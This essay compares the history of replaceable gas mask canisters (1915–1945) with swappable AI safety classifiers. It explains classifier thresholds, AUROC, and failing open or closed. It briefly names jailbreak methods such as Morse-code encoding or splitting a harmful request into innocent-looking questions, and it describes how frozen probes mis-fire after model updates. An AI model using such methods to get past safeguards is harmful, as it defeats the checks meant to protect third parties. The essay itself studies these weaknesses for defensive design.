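# Interchangeable gas mask filters as a model for swappable AI safety layers

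## What is being compared, and what would the comparison show?

A gas mask filters poisoned air so that its wearer can breathe it. The masks that armies issued in 1915 were cloth pads and hoods soaked in chemicals, so the mask and its filter were one object. By 1945 the usual design was a facepiece with a separate filter canister, as in the British Small Box Respirator of 1916. With this design, an army could respond to a new gas by issuing new canisters while soldiers kept their facepieces.

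Developers of large AI models now build part of their protection in a similar way. One large model answers the user, and smaller programs around it check requests and answers for dangerous content. The developer can replace one of these programs without retraining the large model. Where the resemblance holds, the history of the gas mask is evidence about how far AI safety can rely on parts that engineers upgrade one threat at a time. The resemblance is only partial, because a mask protects its wearer from harmful air, whereas most AI safety components keep a model from helping its user harm somebody else.

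### The canister mask

The US rules on respirators, in eCFR's *Part 84—Approval of Respiratory Protective Devices*, define a facepiece as a component "designed to provide a gas-tight or dust-tight fit with the face". On a gas mask it also holds the eyepieces. The wearer breathes in through the canister, a replaceable container of sorbent, which is a substance such as activated charcoal or soda lime that captures or neutralises a gas. Makers often add chemicals to the charcoal that react with particular gases, so a canister that stops one gas well may do little against another.

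Revoir and Bien describe in *Sorbent Performance* how a sorbent fills up. A fresh bed of carbon removes most of the contaminant, then lets more and more of it through until the air leaving the canister is as contaminated as the air entering it. They express breakthrough as the ratio of the concentration coming out to the concentration going in, so if 500 parts per million (ppm) goes in and 50 ppm comes out, breakthrough is 10%. For testing, it is more useful to define breakthrough as the moment when gas starts to pass through the canister at more than a set concentration.

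The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that approves respirators, sets those concentrations gas by gas. Under NIOSH's *Statement of Standard for Full Facepiece Air Purifying Respirators (APR)* (2003), testers feed the canister phosgene at 250 ppm, and breakthrough occurs when the air leaving it contains 1.25 ppm, or 1/200 of the test concentration. For phosphine, the limit is 1/1,000. The time to breakthrough therefore depends on both the canister and the gas. It also varies with concentration and temperature, as NIOSH (2005) explains in draft guidance for emergency responders. The 2003 standard also limits breathing resistance, since a canister could otherwise stop every gas by blocking the air. At an airflow of 85 litres a minute, the resistance may not exceed 50 mm of water pressure.

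### The AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with the components that make them usable, such as a chat interface and content filters. The base model is the one that answers the user. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

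Some protection sits inside those weights. Developers train the base model on human ratings of its answers and train it against known attacks so that it learns to refuse. Changing this protection requires retraining the model. In that respect, the protection resembles the soaked hood of 1915, whose fabric did the filtering.

Other protection comes from safety layers, which are any components added to a base model to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The kind most like a gas mask canister is a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into harmful and harmless. A classifier is called a guard model if it reads text and an activation probe if it reads the base model's internal states. When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, known as a fallback.

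*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an unusually clear example. In June 2026, the company released one underlying model under two names with different safeguards, like one facepiece with two canisters. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, with blocked requests going to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

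### How a classifier succeeds and fails

Suppose a classifier gives every request a score, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. Ten harmless requests score 5, 10, 12, 15, 20, 22, 25, 30, 62 and 72. Five harmful requests score 60, 71, 80, 90 and 95. The operator sets the threshold at 70, so the classifier flags any request that scores 70 or higher.

The classifier now flags one of the ten harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 10%, and four of the five harmful requests, a detection rate of 80%. These two rates are its operating point. A threshold of 60 would flag all five harmful requests and two harmless ones, while a threshold of 75 would flag three harmful requests and no harmless ones.

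AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The fifteen requests make 50 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in 47 of them, so the AUROC is 0.94.

Adding 40 points to every score, with the threshold still at 70, makes the classifier flag three harmless requests instead of one. It has failed closed, meaning it blocks much more than its operator intended. Subtracting 25 points from the original scores instead makes it fail open, and it catches only one harmful request in five. The AUROC is still 0.94 in both cases because the order of the requests hasn't changed, so an operator who watched only that number would see nothing wrong.

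A jailbreak is a different kind of failure, in which the person whose request scored 90 rewrites it in Morse code, or splits it into several innocent-looking questions, and the new version scores 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both methods and adds that leading models now resist most of the older ones, but that attackers keep finding new ones. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a whole class of harmful requests.

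Deployed systems need a false-positive rate far below 10%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. An earlier generation of the system had refused 0.38% of live traffic, and their final version flagged 0.05%. Some of the refused or flagged requests were presumably harmful, so the false-positive rates were even lower.

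### Modular and swappable

Ulrich (1995) defines a product's architecture by its functions, how they are assigned to physical parts, and how the interfaces between those parts are specified. Here, a part is modular if it has a fixed interface, and swappable if someone can replace it without changing the rest. Many writers treat the two as the same. Continuous Architecture's *Modularity*, a glossary entry for software designers, lists the freedom to change one part alone among the consequences of a modular design. The Christensen Institute uses the word more strictly, only for interfaces with no unpredictable interdependencies. The distinction matters because a part can have a fixed interface and still depend on its neighbours in ways that the interface does not specify.

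The NIOSH standard for modern gas mask canisters prescribes a single screw thread, Rd 40 x 1/7, and requires that the wearer be able to replace the canister without special tools, so one maker's canister will screw into another maker's facepiece. The resulting mask may well work, but under NIOSH's 2005 guidance it is no longer in an approved configuration, and responders should make the swap only when the commander at an emergency orders it.

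Updating the model under an activation probe can change the probe's error rate, even if the probe still connects. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted probes to public language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with an updated one and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The new model's internal states had the same dimensions as the old one's, so the probe could still read them. In the worst of the 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. The base model was therefore not swappable, even though the connection was modular, because someone had to reset the threshold after replacing the model.

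### Where the comparison fits

The table pairs each element of the mask with its nearest counterpart in an AI system.

| Gas mask | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer | The user, or the public | **Bad.** The mask protects the person who wears it; the safety layer mostly protects other people. |
| Facepiece | Base model | **Bad.** A facepiece gives off no gas; the base model produces the harmful content. |
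| Canister | Replaceable safety layer, such as a classifier | Fairly good. |
| Thread | The text, or the internal states, that the classifier reads | Good for text, **bad** for internal states. |
| Gas | Harmful requests, and the attacks that disguise them | **Bad.** A gas has a fixed chemistry; the same request can be harmful from one person and harmless from another. |
| Breakthrough | A harmful request that gets past the classifier | Partial. Use exhausts a sorbent but not a classifier. |
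| Breathing resistance | Refusals of harmless requests, and extra computing cost | Good. |
| Approval | Safety grades and outside tests | **Bad.** AI testing is still largely voluntary. |

The first row matters most. The eCFR defines a respirator as a device "designed to provide the wearer with respiratory protection", whereas the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safeguard as a measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". A scrubber on a factory chimney would be a closer physical match for most safety layers, since it also stands between a source of danger and the people outside. The mask is still more instructive in one respect, because an enemy could change the gas.

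This reversal changes people's incentives. A soldier wants the canister to work and has good reason to replace a spent one, but a user who attempts a jailbreak wants the safety layer to fail and can try again after each refusal. Honest users put up with false alarms from a layer that mostly protects other people, whereas a mask makes breathing harder but gives its wearer clean air. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, and acknowledged that users would find this frustrating.

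Replacing the base model can also introduce new dangers, whereas a new facepiece adds no gas to the air around it. The new model may be able to do harmful things that the old one could not, so replacing the model can change the threat surface, meaning the harmful uses a model makes possible and the attacks that work on it.

Some safety layers, like a mask, protect the user from outside threats. An AI agent that reads web pages may encounter a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the text, and a detector protects the user from it. The comparison is much closer for these layers, though most of the evidence on replaceable safeguards concerns misuse by the user.

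The approval row is weak for another reason. A NIOSH certificate is a formal document covering one specified assembly of parts, and the maker may label only masks that match it. The AI examples are grades, targets and test results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, describes safety evaluations that grade a whole system, overall and by hazard. It also warns that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", as an airtight canister would be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a minimal standard for safeguards against misuse. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the revised safeguards on Fable 5.

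### Three claims to test

The case for replaceable safety parts is that they speed up the response to new threats, that engineers can match them to particular threats, and that a regulator can approve them separately from the whole. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make three similar claims in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They want robots to have safety components that people can verify and update independently, that combine to cover different kinds of failure, and that the robot's main model cannot bypass. They also consider the rival view that safety should be trained into the model, and reply that when a well-trained model does err, training alone leaves nothing outside it to stop the error. This is a good argument for an external layer, but it does not show that the layer will be quick to replace or easy to certify.

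The claim about speed depends on which step takes most of the time. A standard thread saves a lot of time if the slow step is designing and fitting the new part, but little if it is noticing the threat or making and distributing the remedy.

Matching parts to threats requires knowing the threat beforehand. NIOSH tells emergency responders to use a canister mask only after they have identified the hazard and its concentration. Requests to an AI system arrive unlabelled, so a developer with five specialised classifiers would probably have to run all five on every request. If each classifier flagged 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the system would flag about 4.9% of them.

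Separate approval is the most demanding of the three claims, and the mask is an awkward precedent for certifying AI safety layers one by one. Under the eCFR, NIOSH "will not issue certificates of approval for any respirator component" and certifies only complete respirators. Separate approval needs modularity in the Christensen Institute's strict sense. A regulator can learn about the finished system by testing a classifier on its own only if the classifier behaves the same way in every system that contains it, and the probes that Shire and Kim left in place often did not behave consistently.

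## How did gas masks keep up with new gases from 1915 to 1945?

We can use dates to test whether replaceable parts speed up the response to new threats. Britain is the most useful case because its army switched from soaked cloth to canisters in the middle of the First World War, while fighting the same enemy. Its quickest responses came before the switch. The canister protected against more gases at higher concentrations, and the army could later improve that protection without collecting every mask.

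### Chlorine and soaked cloth

On 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. According to Heller's US Army study, *Chemical Warfare in World War 1* (1984), they chose chlorine because German industry already produced it in large quantities, it acted at once, and it was dense enough to hold together in a moderate wind. By 10 March a German regiment had installed 5,730 cylinders holding 168 tons of chlorine, and it then waited six weeks for the right conditions. According to Cook's history of Canadian gas masks, *Through Clouded Eyes* (1998), Allied commanders had heard of the plan from spies and prisoners but prepared nothing because they had no idea what such an attack would be like.

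British troops received their first cotton pads on 3 May, eleven days after the attack. They dipped a pad in a chemical solution and held it over the nose and mouth. Nothing kept it in place, so men had to stuff part of it between their teeth. From 20 May they had the Black Veil respirator, a similar pad inside a length of veiling that tied around the head.

*Chemical Warfare* (Fries and West, 1921), a textbook by two officers of the US Army's gas service, gives the recipe for the Black Veil's solution as 10 pounds of sodium thiosulphate, 2.5 pounds of washing soda and 2 pounds of glycerine in 2 gallons of water. Thiosulphate converts chlorine into chloride, the harmless form found in table salt. The reaction also produces acid, which the washing soda neutralises. Both reactions need water, and the glycerine kept the cotton moist so that soldiers didn't have to dip it again before each use.

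The Hypo helmet followed that summer. It was a flannel bag with a small window, which the soldier pulled over his head and tucked into his jacket. Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, developed it after a Canadian sergeant reported seeing Germans with bags over their heads. Sources differ on when every British soldier in France had one. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet* gives 6 June 1915 and Cook gives 6 July, which are 45 and 75 days after the first attack.

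The flannel bag held the same solution as the Black Veil, so the added protection came from its shape. Fries and West describe the Black Veil as hard to fit and prone to leaks, whereas a bag tucked into a buttoned jacket left few gaps. The wearer also drew air through a much larger area of cloth.

### Phosgene and the limits of the hood

The next gas was phosgene, which Cook calls eight times deadlier than chlorine and almost invisible. The Australian War Memorial's *Small box respirator* attributes a large proportion of the war's gas deaths to it. The Hypo helmet gave no protection against phosgene because its thiosulphate destroyed chlorine by reacting with it as a strong oxidiser, and phosgene isn't one.

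This time the British had a warning specific enough to use. Germany had already released the new gas against the Russians, who told the British, and British chemists identified it as phosgene. In November 1915 the army issued the P helmet, whose cloth was soaked in a solution of sodium phenate, a compound made from carbolic acid and caustic soda. Phenate reacts with phosgene to form a harmless ester and common salt, and spare alkali in the solution breaks down more of the gas.

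On 19 December the Germans released a mixture of chlorine and phosgene at Ypres. The British had received protection against it about a month earlier. The attack still caused over a thousand British casualties, most of which Cook attributes to men who put their helmets on too late, took them off too soon or tore them off in panic.

But changing the chemical forced changes elsewhere in the hood. The new solution damaged flannel, so makers switched to two layers of flannelette. Carbon dioxide in the wearer's breath used up the alkali, so they added a valve that let him breathe out without sending air back through the cloth. The soaking solution was therefore not a swappable part in the previous section's sense, because the choice of fabric and the need for a valve both depended on it.

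In January 1916, the British began issuing the PH helmet, which added hexamethylenetetramine (hexamine), a compound that also reacts with phosgene. Fries and West put the P helmet's limit at 300 ppm of phosgene and the PH helmet's at 1,000 ppm. The hood's design was otherwise the same, so the added chemical had about tripled the limit. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the army treated P helmets with the new mixture and issued them as PH helmets.

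A soldier had to hand in his whole hood to have it re-treated, because the protective chemicals were soaked into the cloth that covered his head. These chemicals decayed in air even if the hood was never exposed to gas. The British set up factories at their bases in France where workers washed old helmets, dipped them in fresh solution and sent them back to the front. An army that relied on soaked hoods therefore needed a steady supply of spares. Each Canadian soldier received two PH helmets.

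By spring 1916 the design was close to its limit. The Germans had packed their cylinders more closely to make denser clouds, and an attack on 27 April killed 338 British soldiers. Cook reports that some men in PH helmets could get enough air only if they kept completely still. He adds that the cloth could not hold more chemicals unless the army weakened the solution that protected against chlorine. Fries and West list "incapable of further development" among the helmet's faults.

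Cloth masks were probably limited by the practice of putting every chemical into a single bath, where each new ingredient displaced an old one. Cloth with the chemicals in separate layers may have been able to do more. The French M-2 mask had many layers of muslin, some treated with one chemical mixture and the rest with another. American experimenters separated the ingredients further, using twenty layers for hexamine, ten for a mixture of nickel sulphate and sodium carbonate, and ten for an oily mixture based on castor oil. Fries and West report that in a laboratory test at one part of gas per thousand of air, the American version held back phosgene for 65 minutes and chlorine for 60.

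The hoods also did almost nothing against tear gas, so from June 1915 the British issued separate goggles as an add-on. Many soldiers wore only the goggles because they found them much more comfortable than the hood. In mid-1917 the Germans used a gas that was both lethal and tear-producing, and Cook counts dozens of casualties among men who had protected only their eyes. The Canadians withdrew the goggles in June 1917, and the British did so three months later.

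### The box respirator

By early 1916 the British had several reasons to design a new mask, including denser gas clouds and German shells that contained newer compounds such as chloropicrin and superpalite. Fries and West name these shells among the reasons for the box respirator, so the British responded to chloropicrin with a completely new mask rather than a new filter on an existing one.

The Large Box Respirator came first. It had a big canister of chemicals, with a mouthpiece and nose clip instead of a facepiece, and The Lonsdale Battalion's *Box respirator* notes that the wearer needed separate goggles. The army gave it to specialists such as machine gunners and artillery observers. The Small Box Respirator replaced it for general use. British units received it between August and December 1916, and the Canadians from late November. It weighed about 1.5 kilograms and had a close-fitting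 rubberised facepiece connected by a hose to a canister in a satchel on the chest.

The canister removed gas with two materials. Fries and West describe an early British filling of 675 cubic centimetres, made up of 40% wood charcoal and 60% soda lime. Gas molecules stick to the walls of the charcoal's many tiny pores, a process called adsorption. Adsorption works best on heavy vapours that condense easily, such as chloropicrin. Soda lime, a granular mixture of lime and caustic soda, neutralises acid gases. Phosgene requires both materials because it reacts with moisture on the charcoal to form carbon dioxide and hydrochloric acid, and the soda lime takes up the acid.

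The soaked hood used thiosulphate against chlorine and phenate against phosgene, so each new gas could require a new reagent. Charcoal, whatever its container, needs no particular reaction with most of the vapours it holds, so it can stop gases that its makers never considered. An army with a good charcoal canister had less need to replace it whenever the enemy changed gas.

The seal improved at the same time. The wearer gripped a rubber mouthpiece between his teeth and wore a clip on his nose, so all the air he breathed came through the canister even if the facepiece leaked. Fries and West call this a "double line of protection". The facepiece came in six sizes.

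The canister lasted about forty hours of wear, by Cook's figure, and then had to be replaced. Replacing it therefore usually renewed the same protection and only occasionally upgraded it.

The respirator also had a weak point that the hood lacked. The Canadian War Museum's *Small-Box Respirator* explains that if the corrugated hose tore, outside air could reach the wearer without passing through the canister. The army therefore sent men to mobile stations for inspections and repairs, and told them to keep a PH helmet as a backup. The precaution was sensible, because an examination of 1,082 Small Box Respirators found that a quarter had damage that would have reduced or removed their protection. But soldiers didn't want to carry two masks, and they lost about nine million PH helmets while losing almost none of the new respirators.

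### The German screw-in canister

Germany adopted a replaceable canister before Britain did. The Australian War Memorial's *Gas mask* describes a rubberised cotton mask of a type the German army first issued in late 1915. The canister screwed without a hose into a threaded socket on a steel plate opposite the mouth. The socket used a standard thread that Osram already mass-produced for light bulbs. Later German masks took the same type of canister.

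The memorial's example appears to date from early 1917, but its canister is stamped 21 June 1918. The mask may have stayed in service for years with fresh canisters, although the memorial warns that its staff may have fitted this canister for display.

The best evidence about the filling is Fries and West's description of a canister of the September 1916 type, which had three layers of sorbent between wire screens. The Deutschlandmuseum says that German filters before the 1917 mask used cotton fabric and worked far less well. If the three-layer canister was already in use in 1916, that can't be true of every earlier filter, but it may be true of the first ones.

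The measurements for 1917 and 1918 show that the canister's contents were upgraded within nearly the same volume. In 1917 the canister held 85 cubic centimetres of impregnated charcoal between two layers of another chemical sorbent, which together took up 150 cubic centimetres. In 1918 it held 185 cubic centimetres of charcoal and a single 45-cubic-centimetre layer of the other sorbent. Charcoal's share of the volume rose from just over a third to four-fifths, while the total volume fell slightly and the weight dropped from 117 grams to 87. A soldier could have made this upgrade by unscrewing one canister and screwing in another, and the German kit included a container for a spare.

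The standard thread also let the Germans change the facepiece without redesigning the canister. The collector's page *german gask masks part 1* (2014) describes how, in 1916, they gave the facepiece a more rigid frame and an extra strap across the forehead for a better fit. They also made the mask smaller, because it had no exhalation valve and stale breath collected inside. In 1917 they switched from rubberised cloth to leather. The Deutschlandmuseum connects the leather mask with a tighter seal, while Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, attributes the leather to a shortage of rubber, and both could be right.

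The French later adopted a mask very like the German one, with a screw-in canister, but Fries and West note that its thread was different, so the two armies could not use each other's canisters.

### Smoke that passed through charcoal

In July 1917 the Germans introduced diphenylchlorarsine, an arsenic compound that caused sneezing, nausea and vomiting. According to *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history (Brophy, Miles and Cochrane, 1988), it got through Allied canisters because it was a cloud of very fine solid particles rather than a gas. Gas molecules move so rapidly that they soon hit a sorbent grain and stick, but the air carried the much larger, slower particles through the gaps between the grains. A man who vomited inside his mask had to take it off, which exposed him to the lethal gas the Germans fired at the same time.

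The canister needed another layer, a dense mat of fibres, to catch the particles before the sorbent removed the gas. More or better charcoal would not have solved the problem. Fries and West say that the new compound made such filters necessary, and the American mask of 1919 had one built into its canister.

The German version is the simplest upgrade recorded. Three springs clipped a steel frame, holding a sheet of porous, paper-like material and a fine wire mesh, to the front of the existing canister. *Gas mask accessories*, another collector's page (Mentyjærvi), describes the construction in detail, and a picture of German equipment in Fries and West shows the same object under the name "smoke filter extension". A forum post, *leather gas mask m17 with container* (Chasemuseum), mentions a similar attachment for the British respirator, but this is weak evidence.

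The German army introduced diphenylchlorarsine, a toxic smoke, and also protected its own men from it, presumably because they had to advance through it or because the Allies might copy it. Mentyjærvi believes the British invented it and the Germans had to respond quickly, but the official history contradicts this, and Fries and West quote a chemist who doubted that the Allies would ever have made it. Sources date the snap-on filter to mid-1917 or mid-1918, so it came out either with the smoke or about a year later.

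Fear of the same smokes returned in 1940. According to the Gas Mask and Respirator Wiki, British air raid wardens had to fit an extra filter called the Contex to every civilian's mask after May of that year. *Civilian Duty Respirator*, a page about a private collection, also mentions an additional filter from 1940, which it spells "Context". Both are enthusiasts' accounts, not official records, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the Contex was an even larger upgrade than the German one, covering a whole population without replacing anyone's mask. British civilians never faced an arsenical attack, so the filter was never tested in one.

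American engineers kept working on the particle layer during the Second World War. In 1940 their canisters used a mat of cellulose fibre containing fine carbon, which worked well against solid smokes but poorly against liquid droplets. The US Army then developed machines that made smoke screens from oil, and Brophy and colleagues report that the oil damaged the Army's own filter paper. Adding asbestos solved the problem, and the engineers later replaced the asbestos with esparto grass, which was easier to breathe through.

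### Treated charcoal for light gases

The best-documented improvement to a canister came in 1942 and 1943. At the time, the US Army named each mask by its facepiece, canister and carrier, so the M1A2-9A1-4 had an M1A2 facepiece, an M9A1 canister and an M4 carrier. The M9A1 canister contained copper-treated charcoal and 20% soda lime. It gave good protection against chloropicrin, phosgene, mustard gas vapour and the arsenic compound lewisite, but only fair protection against hydrogen cyanide and cyanogen chloride.

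These two gases have small, light molecules that plain charcoal holds weakly. The French had fired both in the First World War without much apparent effect, and other armies had lost interest. The weak protection against them began to look dangerous when the Americans found glass grenades of hydrogen cyanide among captured Japanese weapons.

The remedy was to treat the charcoal with metals that would react with the gases. Early in 1942 the Americans followed a British discovery and added silver, which improved protection against hydrogen cyanide and phosgene. Later that year they removed the soda lime because they found it no longer contributed enough to justify keeping it. In July 1943 they added chromium, which protected against cyanogen chloride even in laboratory conditions that simulated a humid, semitropical climate. The new charcoal went into the M9A2 canister. Brophy and colleagues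 record that American experts considered it better than the sorbent in German or Japanese canisters.

The same American service was considering cyanogen chloride as a weapon, because tests on captured masks had shown that it would get through German and Japanese canisters in humid air. The historians doubt that the service would have adopted the gas if its own mask had not improved. The service standardised the M9A2 canister on 23 July 1943 and cyanogen chloride on 3 September, and later filled almost 90,000 bombs with the gas.

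Brophy and colleagues thought cyanogen chloride bombs would have worked at first, forcing Japanese soldiers to tear off their masks. They thought Japan and Germany could in time have made the gas useless by treating their own charcoal. The new canisters would have fully protected soldiers from the gas, but only those who were still alive when the canisters arrived.

In the Second World War, the main European armies did not return to large-scale gas warfare against each other, and the United States used no toxic agents. Evidence for the later canisters therefore comes from laboratories and proving grounds, whereas British hoods had faced real attacks within weeks of leaving the factory. Nerve gases were a more serious gap in American knowledge than cyanogen chloride. Germany had discovered them, but the Americans learned of them only after the war, and American detectors could not have given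 timely warning of an attack.

### How long the responses took

The table lists each threat with the equipment used to counter it. The delay is the time from the first important use of the gas to the date when soldiers received the equipment or an army adopted it.

| Threat | First use | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 22 April 1915 | Cotton pads, 3 May 1915 | 11 days |
| Chlorine | 22 April 1915 | Hypo helmet for all British troops, 6 June or 6 July 1915 | 45 or 75 days |
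| Phosgene, against the British | 19 December 1915 | P helmet, November 1915 | About a month **early** |
| Phosgene, in high concentrations | 19 December 1915 | PH helmet, January to February 1916 | 1 to 2 months |
| Denser clouds and new gas shells | By early 1916 | Small Box Respirator, August to December 1916 | Roughly 6 to 11 months |
| Arsenical smoke | July 1917 | German snap-on filter, mid-1917 or mid-1918 | None, or about a year |
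| Cyanogen chloride | October 1916 | American chromium-treated charcoal, July 1943 | Almost 27 years |

For most of the years covered by the last figure, no army thought the gas worth defending against, so the figure doesn't measure how fast anyone could work. Comparing the hoods with the Small Box Respirator is not quite fair either, because the respirator was a new invention with many parts, while the P helmet was an old hood treated with a new chemical solution.

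Even so, the table gives little evidence that replaceable canisters made responses fast. The British had the P helmet ready in time because the Russians had warned them and their chemists had identified the gas. In April 1915 they had warnings too, but did not understand them. Screwing in a canister takes less than a minute, but learning which gas the enemy had, finding a chemical that stopped it and making millions of helmets or canisters took weeks or months under either design.

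Canisters made repeated improvement easier. Fries and West report that during eighteen months of American work on the mask, the canister went through types A to L while the facepiece changed more gradually. The Germans were still improving canisters in the Second World War. The US Army's *TM-E 30-451 Handbook on German Military Forces* says that a new canister, the FE 42, was replacing the FE 41 on the same facepiece. The FE 42 was more efficient, but it was also an inch taller and over a third heavier, so part of the improvement probably came from using more material.

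### Where the improvement came from

Nobody ran an experiment that separated the effects of a better seal, a better sorbent and a replaceable canister, but some of the changes come close. The Hypo and PH helmets both lacked replaceable filters. The Hypo helmet improved on the Black Veil with the same solution, so its gain came from the mask's shape. The PH helmet kept the shape of the P helmet and improved on it through chemistry.

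The Small Box Respirator changed three things at once. It had a sorbent that worked against more gases, a mouthpiece that made leaks in the facepiece less dangerous, and a canister that soldiers could replace. Most of the immediate gain must have come from the sorbent and the mouthpiece, because a respirator with the same canister permanently sealed to the hose would have protected its first wearers just as well for about forty hours.

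After that, replaceability mattered because it let an army renew a spent sorbent without discarding a good facepiece. It also let the Germans in 1918 and the Americans in 1943 supply better charcoal by changing only the filter. The Canadian War Museum notes that the basic design of the Small Box Respirator lasted until 1942–43, although its materials and construction improved. The PH helmet, which could not be upgraded this way, was the standard British mask for less than a year.

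The masks also had faults that no canister could correct. Mustard gas, used from July 1917, burned skin that the mask did not cover. The mouthpiece dried the throat, the eyepieces fogged, and Cook cites an estimate that wearing a respirator halved a soldier's fighting efficiency. American troops in 1940 and 1941 had an excellent mask, but it weighed almost five pounds and they left it behind on combat manoeuvres. The army responded with lighter masks, and by July 1944 it had adopted a three-pound model with the canister on the cheek and no hose, which required a new facepiece, canister and carrier.

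## Was each canister made for one gas, and what did approval promise?

Armies in both world wars gave each soldier one canister meant to stop every gas the enemy was likely to use. Canisters for a single gas were mostly for factories, ships and mines, where people knew beforehand what might leak. The choice between the two depended on whether anyone could reliably identify the gas before breathing it. A test or certificate could only cover gases that engineers had thought of.

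### One canister for many gases

The canister that American soldiers carried in 1940 held charcoal, soda lime and a mechanical filter for smoke. According to the US War Department's field manual *Defense Against Chemical Attack* (1940), it gave full protection against lung irritants such as phosgene, tear gases, and the smokes that cause sneezing and vomiting, at any concentration likely in the field. The American Expeditionary Forces' *Defense Against Gas* (1919) had told American officers in France that their respirator gave "absolute protection" against phosgene, tear gas and the arsenical smokes, with mustard gas as the main exception.

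The War Department taught soldiers that phosgene smelled like new-cut hay, mustard gas like garlic or horseradish, and lewisite like geraniums. Telling gases apart by smell helped them choose first aid and judge how long the ground would stay dangerous. It would have been a poor way to choose a canister, because a man who could smell phosgene was already breathing it, and a few breaths at an average field concentration were enough to make him a casualty.

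German shells also held mixtures. Green Cross 1 shells contained chloropicrin and diphosgene, a close relative of phosgene. Green Cross 2 shells combined diphosgene with diphenylchlorarsine, the smoke that had passed through earlier Allied canisters. A soldier with a separate canister for each gas would have needed two at once against either shell.

Even the general canister did not stop carbon monoxide or ammonia, and the War Department warned soldiers not to use it for fighting fires or in industrial accidents involving ammonia. The department expected any new weapons to be variations on the known types, so it thought that knowing how to protect against those types would help against the new ones.

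An American canister had already failed because it was designed for too few gases. In May 1917 the War Department asked the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency set up to make mining safer, for 25,000 gas masks to send overseas. Spelce, Rehak and colleagues recount in *Pre-World War I Firefighter Respirators and the U.S. Bureau of Mines* how the bureau copied the British box respirator and enlarged its canister. It tested the sorbent against chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, with excellent results, and more than 20,000 masks left for Europe before the end of June. British tests then showed that the masks gave too little protection against chloropicrin and other new German gases, and the army used them only for training.

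### Canisters for one gas

American chemists built specialised canisters too. The Chemical Warfare Service's *Summary of Achievements*, which covers its gas mask research in 1917 and 1918, describes an ammonia canister that the Navy and some industrial plants needed. The first version held pumice soaked in sulphuric acid. The acid and ammonia reacted so strongly that the canister needed a box of salt crystals to cool it and a felt filter to catch the fumes. In machine tests, it gave complete protection for about 40 minutes against air containing 1% ammonia, and for about 20 minutes against 2%. Men who tried it in a gas chamber at 2% found the skin irritation unbearable after only four or five minutes.

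Canisters for carbon monoxide instead used a catalyst, a material that makes the gas react without being consumed itself. In principle the catalyst could work indefinitely, but only in dry air, so the canister also held calcium chloride to absorb moisture. A small Navy version lasted up to four hours before the drying agent gave out.

These fillings help explain why nobody put them all into the standard canister. The acid in the ammonia canister would have neutralised soda lime on contact, and the catalyst needed its own drying layer. Combining fillings was sometimes possible, and one drawing from the same research shows the carbon monoxide catalyst and its drier stacked between two layers of the ordinary war gas mixture. But each addition took up space in a canister that a soldier had to carry and breathe through.

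In industry, colour codes help workers pick the right filter. The eCFR requires the colours and markings of chemical cartridges, which are smaller versions of the canister, to follow an American standard from 1973. It uses white for acid gases, black for organic vapours and green for ammonia. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, notes that a newer standard has replaced it, although a 1967 edition still applies by law to some employers, such as pulp and paper mills, where managers know which bleaching chemicals are on site.

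Even these colours mostly stand for families of gases. In industry, an ammonia canister was made for ammonia, but a white one covered a whole class of acids. "One canister per gas" is therefore only partly right for industry, and it is wrong for armies.

The modern canister for US emergency responders is a general-purpose civilian canister. NIOSH and the US Army listed 139 possible terrorist threats: 110 chemical agents, 13 biological agents and 16 radioactive materials. NIOSH sorted them into seven families and chose ten gases and one oil mist to represent them all in canister tests. In its current handbook, NIOSH (2025) describes such hazards as constantly evolving, so the list may need to grow.

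NIOSH forbids using a canister in unknown air, even one that covers 139 agents. Responders must know the gas and its concentration. They must also know that the concentration is below the level immediately dangerous to life or health and that the air contains enough oxygen. Otherwise they need a self-contained breathing apparatus, which supplies clean air from a tank.

Soldiers had little choice but to wear general canisters in air that nobody had measured. An army could hardly give every man a breathing apparatus, and the enemy was likely to use one of a fairly short list of gases. A specialised filter works only if someone has identified the threat beforehand. A general filter requires less information, but someone still has to know that the threat belongs to a family it can stop. AI developers receive unlabelled requests, so their position is closer to the soldier's than to the paper mill's.

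### How engineers tested them

*Methods of Testing Gas Masks and Absorbents* (Fieldner, Oberfell and colleagues, 1919) describes three stages of testing that the Americans developed during the war. They tested the sorbent in a glass tube, then the whole canister on a machine, and finally the complete mask on men in a gas chamber.

For the tube test, a technician filled a tube 2 cm wide with sorbent grains to a depth of 10 cm. Air at 50% relative humidity, usually containing 1,000 ppm of the test gas, then flowed through at 500 cubic centimetres a minute per square centimetre of cross-section, or 1,571 cubic centimetres a minute in total. The depth was about the same as in a finished canister, and the flow matched the breathing of a man doing moderate work. Because these conditions were fixed, differences between results came mainly from the sorbents.

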